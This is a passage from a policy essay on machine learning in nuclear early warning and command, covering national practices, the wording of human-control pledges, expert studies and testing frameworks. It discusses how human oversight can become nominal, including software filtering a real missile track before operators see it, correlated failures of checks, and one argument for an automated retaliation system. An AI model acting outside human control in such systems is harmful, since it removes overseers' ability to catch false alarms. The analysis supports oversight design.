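One of Mishra and Reiner's examples is harder to explain as a matter of definition. NORAD uses a tool called Pathfinder to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture. Mishra and Reiner report that operators can now assess threats faster, but they don't say how often the combined picture is wrong.

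In *On the Precipice* (2026), Peter Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, writes that the United States has made no explicit decision to integrate AI into the critical decision points of NC3. In Hirsh's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists says that, as far as he and his colleagues could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on the subject. These accounts could all be true, because tools can enter a warning system one program at a time without anyone deciding how much AI the whole system should contain.

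In a June 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, the defence researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said that some work continued, for example on cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but that the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

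That is only partly reassuring, because intelligence analysis supplies strategic warning. Shanahan worries that officials could make nuclear decisions without knowing that AI had shaped their understanding of events. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Cotton presented closer integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities as a benefit of AI. Experts Hirsh interviewed found this integration troubling because it makes decisions about nuclear and conventional targets harder to keep separate.

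American law contains little about early warning. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 is a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It mentions the functioning of weapons, the validation of orders and "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. The last two apply after a president has decided. The quoted policy does not bar machine-learning classifiers from the warning chain or set a test they must pass. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills on human accountability and human skills in military AI, but Congress had not passed them by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

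### Russia, China and other nuclear states

Russia's best-known automated nuclear system, Perimeter, dates from the Soviet period, and no reliable account describes it as using machine learning. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) explains how it worked, drawing on information from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it. Leaders could switch Perimeter on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and its links to the military leadership had failed, authority to retaliate passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the missiles below. Hoffman writes that Soviet designers considered a version without the officers but did not build it.

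In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Claims that it is fully automatic, or that Russia has since added AI, go beyond this evidence. Yarynich defended the system as a protection against hasty launches, because leaders who trusted it could wait for proof of an attack. But the officers in the bunker would have much less evidence, and would have to trust the sensors when they could not reach anyone senior.

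Under Russia's published nuclear policy, revised in November 2024, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The policy's conditions for possible use include reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies. It does not define "reliable", and a classifier would influence whether data are judged reliable.

China has disclosed little about its warning system. Vladimir Putin announced in October 2019 that Russia was helping China build one. In its annual reports on the Chinese military, the Pentagon describes new infrared satellites and large radars, and says China is moving towards "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch under attack. These are a rival's assessments, and China disputes the general picture. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), a Reuters story, reports a Pentagon estimate that China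 had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. Chinese academics dismissed Western assessments as "exaggerations".

China also has a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. That policy is compatible with launching on warning, because a government that believes a warning also believes that its enemy has already fired. China's leaders could therefore break their pledge without knowing it if they acted on a false alarm.

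The public case that China has better sensors is much stronger than the case that machine-learning software interprets their data. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries, but he was describing military decisions in general.

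Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and France uses submarines and aircraft, so neither has to launch within minutes to save missiles in silos. In a 2022 defence policy statement, Britain promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in strategic systems, which does not rule out such use. France, Britain and the United States made a similar promise to the United Nations that year.

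India and Pakistan have each published an outline of who can authorise nuclear use. In India it is a political council chaired by the prime minister, and in Pakistan it is the National Command Authority. Neither government appears to have published anything on learned software in nuclear warning. The short distance between the countries limits what such software could do. A missile with a range of 700 kilometres, roughly the distance between the two capitals, lands after about six minutes according to the flight-time formula in the first section. American warning teams need four minutes just to state their confidence, according to Blair's schedule.

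### What the pledges of human control cover

Several governments have promised that people will control nuclear decisions. The wording differs in ways that matter for warning software.

| Date | Who made the statement | What people are to control | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Britain, France and the United States | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Any mention of AI |
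| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, assessment and the preparation of options |
| March 2025 | US Strategic Command | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | A definition of "critical" |
| November 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi, as described by an American official | Military decisions that involve AI, above all "major military actions" | A written text and any specific reference to nuclear weapons |

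The 2024 statement was the first in which the United States and China addressed AI and nuclear weapons together. The two governments had held formal talks on AI in Geneva that May, but Reuters understood that the talks had not covered nuclear decisions. China's official summary of the leaders' meeting agreed with the American account. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, call the statement a valuable first step.

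Governments have also avoided broader commitments. Shanahan notes that the US State Department's first draft of a multinational political declaration on military AI recommended human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI", the administration's term for AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency gave a more general version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI remains under human control. DNA India's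 *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reported that Xi had used much the same words at the White House in September.

As Bessent describes it, the new understanding covers more military activity than the 2024 statement but sets a weaker requirement, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to settle which actions count as major.

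Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. It reaffirmed that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, with no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The article mentions no commitment on AI in nuclear command. Putin said no one would be forced to comply with the declaration.

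All these statements allow a person to decide based on an assessment produced by software. Suppose a classifier mistakes sunlight for a missile launch, a second program predicts that the missile will hit Washington, and a third drafts three responses. Staff read the results to the president, who picks one of the responses. A human has decided to use nuclear weapons, as the 2024 statement requires, even though software supplied every fact and option the president considered.

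The 2022 and 2025 wording is stronger because it covers actions that inform the decision, but how much stronger depends on what counts as critical. If a filter deletes a real missile's track before any operator sees it, software alone has taken an action that affected what the president knew. A strict reader would call that a breach, while a lenient reader would say people remain in the loop because they still review every track that reaches them. Neither the 2022 paper nor Cotton's testimony, as Shanahan and Hays quote them, makes clear which reading is right.

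A pledge can also weaken in practice without a change in its wording. The Federation's memo warns that trust in software can turn a person who makes decisions into one who watches software make them. Other governments could not detect this change, because they cannot inspect how an officer uses a screen. Pledges are still worth having because they make it harder for a government to defend an openly automatic launch system, but they do much less to control mistaken warnings.

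### What the expert studies asked

Researchers have used workshops, interviews and document analysis to study AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). These methods cannot measure an error rate, but each can reveal something that official statements omit.

On 10 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held one of the larger workshops, a day of scenarios in Washington for more than 60 senior officials, technical experts and members of civil society. According to its report, *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025), they discussed how new AI might change deterrence and stability over the next five years, and identified both opportunities and risks. In December the institute announced a second phase in *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025), calling for guidelines and technical standards and planning four working groups,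 on competition, global perspectives, technical trends, and norms and governance.

A workshop like this can find many ways for a system to fail, because a radar specialist and a diplomat will think of different ones, but it is poor at ranking them by probability. The organisers deliberately excluded artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks, and anything more powerful. Hays thinks the NC3 systems now entering service will probably operate in an era of superintelligence. He gives little argument for this forecast, but if he is even partly right, the workshop left out the conditions in which much of the new equipment will operate.

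The Federation of American Scientists held an unclassified day-long workshop on 27 February 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. That workshop led to the Federation's *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), and a later one in the same series led to a second report (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The Future of Life Institute funded both reports. Its concerns may have influenced which questions came up, but that is no reason to dismiss the reports. The lack of classified discussion is a bigger limitation, because the people who knew the real systems best could not talk about them.

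Hays's paper for the Federation relies on documents, history and an imagined first strike rather than a group discussion. He sees promise in combining sensor data, detecting anomalies, modelling an adversary's reactions and keeping communications working under attack. His main conclusion is that NC3 needs to remain reliable when parts of it fail, even if that makes it somewhat slower. He also considers nominal human oversight inadequate because it tends to fail under time pressure and cognitive overload.

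The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, interviewed 32 experts for a report published in November 2025. According to NTI (2025), the study grew out of its science advisers' concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because AI and other technologies can corrupt the information people use to make decisions. Because this concern prompted the interviews, it is not evidence that the 32 experts shared it.

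Alice Saltini's *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* (2023), written for the European Leadership Network, compares thinking in the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, drawing partly on interviews. It assesses risk by the type of AI and its use, so it does not treat a simple rule-based filter and a large language model as the same technology. Interviews can show how officials interpret phrases such as "human control". But officials have reasons to sound cautious in front of a foreign researcher, so their answers are better evidence of the position their governments want to present than of what their engineers are building.

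These studies agree more on the danger of relying on a human check than on what to do about it. Many of the same specialists attend the workshops, write the papers and cite one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than several independent findings would be.

### Adopt, confine or exclude

Cotton states the case for adoption well in his testimony. Commanders have more data than people can read in the time available, and AI can help them understand it sooner while authority stays with humans. The Federation accepts part of this argument in its memo, noting that better processing of satellite and radar data could give leaders more time. A few writers have gone much further. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that shrinking warning times might require an automated system that could order retaliation by itself.

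Critics of adoption answer that staff might use the time saved to brief the president sooner instead of checking the alarm. Hays warns that automated acceleration could bypass the sensors needed for confirmation, and compares this to the Vincennes disaster. His general point stands, although the comparison is weak because that crew misread correct data. It is also unclear from Cotton's word "accelerate" whether the extra minutes would be used to deliberate or to launch sooner.

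Supporters can reply that procedures determine how staff use the time. A commander could require radar confirmation whatever the software's confidence level. This is a good answer if the rule holds in a crisis, but the 2011 instruction let site commanders drop one safeguard in those conditions. That suggests such rules are most likely to be dropped during a crisis, when they are most needed.

According to Hays, most analysts would confine AI to supporting roles. He sorts possible uses into three levels of risk. He rates predictive maintenance, equipment monitoring and training simulators as low-risk. Targeting assistance, automatic message routing and sorting information in command centres are medium-risk, the last because it can change how leaders see a battle. High-risk uses include launching without human authorisation and launch-on-warning decisions driven by opaque or unverified models.

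These boundaries are hard to keep. In a crisis, a tool approved for sorting routine messages could end up determining which warning an officer reads first. Shanahan is concerned about errors spreading between systems, including from conventional systems that no one classed as nuclear. Safety reviewers who assess each tool separately could approve all of them and miss their combined effects.

Those who favour confinement can answer by classifying uses instead of products, and reviewing a tool again whenever staff connect it to something new. Shanahan proposes mapping AI's possible influences on nuclear decisions, from the most likely to the most dangerous, and giving the results to senior leaders. He admits that the analysis would be complex. The map would also be out of date soon after each software update, so an office would have to maintain it permanently.

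Fewer experts have argued in print for keeping learned software out of both warning and decision support. Saltini came close in July 2023, when she called for a moratorium on integrating AI into nuclear decision-making. *AI, Nuclear Risks, and the NPT*, from the disarmament group Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, argues that the capability of deployed AI is growing faster than safety assurance. That argument would support exclusion, though the group does not clearly endorse it. Shanahan sees nuclear operations as perhaps the best case for the precautionary principle, and considers today's language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. But he does not want to halt AI adoption, and he expects AI to be valuable in areas such as warhead safety.

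Excluding AI also has drawbacks, because the existing system is not safe. Simple hardware and ordinary software caused the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and American crews face far more tracks today. Rejecting a good AI filter would leave them with that workload. An agreement to exclude AI would also be almost impossible to verify, so a government that honoured it might suspect that its rival had not.

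Advocates of exclusion have a reasonable reply to each objection. Engineers could trace and fix those old faults more easily than a learned model's mistakes. And a government can benefit even if its rival does not comply, because mistakes in its own warning system could start a war whatever software the other side uses. These arguments are stronger for excluding a model that reports with confidence that an attack is under way than for excluding one that schedules repairs.

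Much of the disagreement depends on whether tests could show that a tool reduces false alarms without causing missed attacks or making crews less vigilant. Such evidence would remove most of the reason for excluding the tool. If no feasible test could provide it, supporters of adoption would be asking a government to accept the benefit without proof.

### Thresholds, tests and who could run them

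The Federation's memo proposes a standard framework for assessing AI in American nuclear systems. Testers would first measure how often a model produces false statements, using data similar to what it would process in service, which may be highly secret. They would then have operators use the model in realistic conditions, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Finally, they would attack the model with methods such as corrupted training data and misleading inputs, and observe how the software and the operators respond.

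The list is sensible, and its second part would supply what the experiments on students and cadets could not. But the memo describes what to measure without setting a passing score. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), Saltini and Yanliang Pan suggest borrowing from civil nuclear power, where regulators judge a design by its calculated risk as well as by whether it follows the rules. American regulators' guideline, for example, is that a reactor's core should have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious damage per year.

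Suppose a government accepted at most a one-in-a-million chance per year that a false alarm would lead to a launch. If the software sent one false warning a year, the people and procedures after it would have to stop all but one in a million false warnings. Three successive checks that each caught 99 out of 100 would meet that target if they failed independently. Testers could examine each check separately with about 300 staged false warnings, as in the simulator test for crews.

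Independence would be much harder to establish. If all three checks failed together once in every 1,000 false warnings because everyone trusted the same confident report, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 1,000. That is a thousand times the limit, although each check would still pass its own test. Reactor engineers face the same difficulty, but they have years of failure data on pumps and valves. In Barrett and colleagues' estimate of the yearly risk of inadvertent war, the top of the 90% range was 350 times the bottom. No one could use an estimate that uncertain to decide whether a new program had met a limit of one in a million.

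Comparing the new software with the existing system would be easier. Engineers could run both for a year without letting crews act on the new software's output. Analysts would then determine which system was right each time the two disagreed. This would give a useful measure of false alarms and missed test launches, but not of how the software would behave during a real attack. A government could require the new software to catch every launch that the old system caught. Staged exercises could supply some of the rare cases.

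This work would require access to secret data. The memo proposes that several Pentagon offices and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, write the framework together. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office would apply it. The memo also proposes giving the digital and AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees nuclear modernisation and currently has no members focused on AI.

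All these bodies belong to the government that wants the software, and Strategic Command would be judging tools that its own staff had requested. But Strategic Command knows the operating conditions best, so excluding it would make the tests worse. Hays wants independent audits, with teams that attack the software and continuous checks after it enters service. He names proprietary software and excessive compartmentalisation (dividing secrets among small groups) as the main barriers. For example, an auditor who can examine only the infrared classifier cannot discover that it and the radar classifier were trained on the same simulated attacks.

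Some American institutions could provide more distance without publishing secrets.

| Possible tester | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's operational test office | Reports to Congress as well as the defense secretary | Remains inside the Pentagon, which ordered deep cuts to its staff in 2025 |
| GAO | Answers to Congress and investigated the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 | Audits programmes more often than it tests models |
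| The nuclear weapons laboratories | Have secure computers and experience in checking one another's warhead designs | Depend on the government department that maintains the warheads |
| A panel of cleared outside scientists | Has no stake in the software's success | Would need officials to grant access to data and operators |

The best arrangement would probably be for a laboratory to run the tests and for GAO to check that the testers had seen all the relevant data. Hays also suggests letting teams of cleared users flag and correct a model's output, with a permanent record of every change. That record would help an auditor find recurring errors. The corrections would also need checking, because an officer can be wrong about a track, and a model retrained on that correction would learn the mistake.

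Officials have good reason to withhold missed-launch rates by missile type, because publishing them could help an enemy choose how to attack. False-alarm counts are less sensitive, and NORAD released counts of its warning conferences even in the tense early 1980s. A new yearly count, published with the dates when new software entered service, would let outsiders see, for the first time in decades, whether alarms were becoming rarer.
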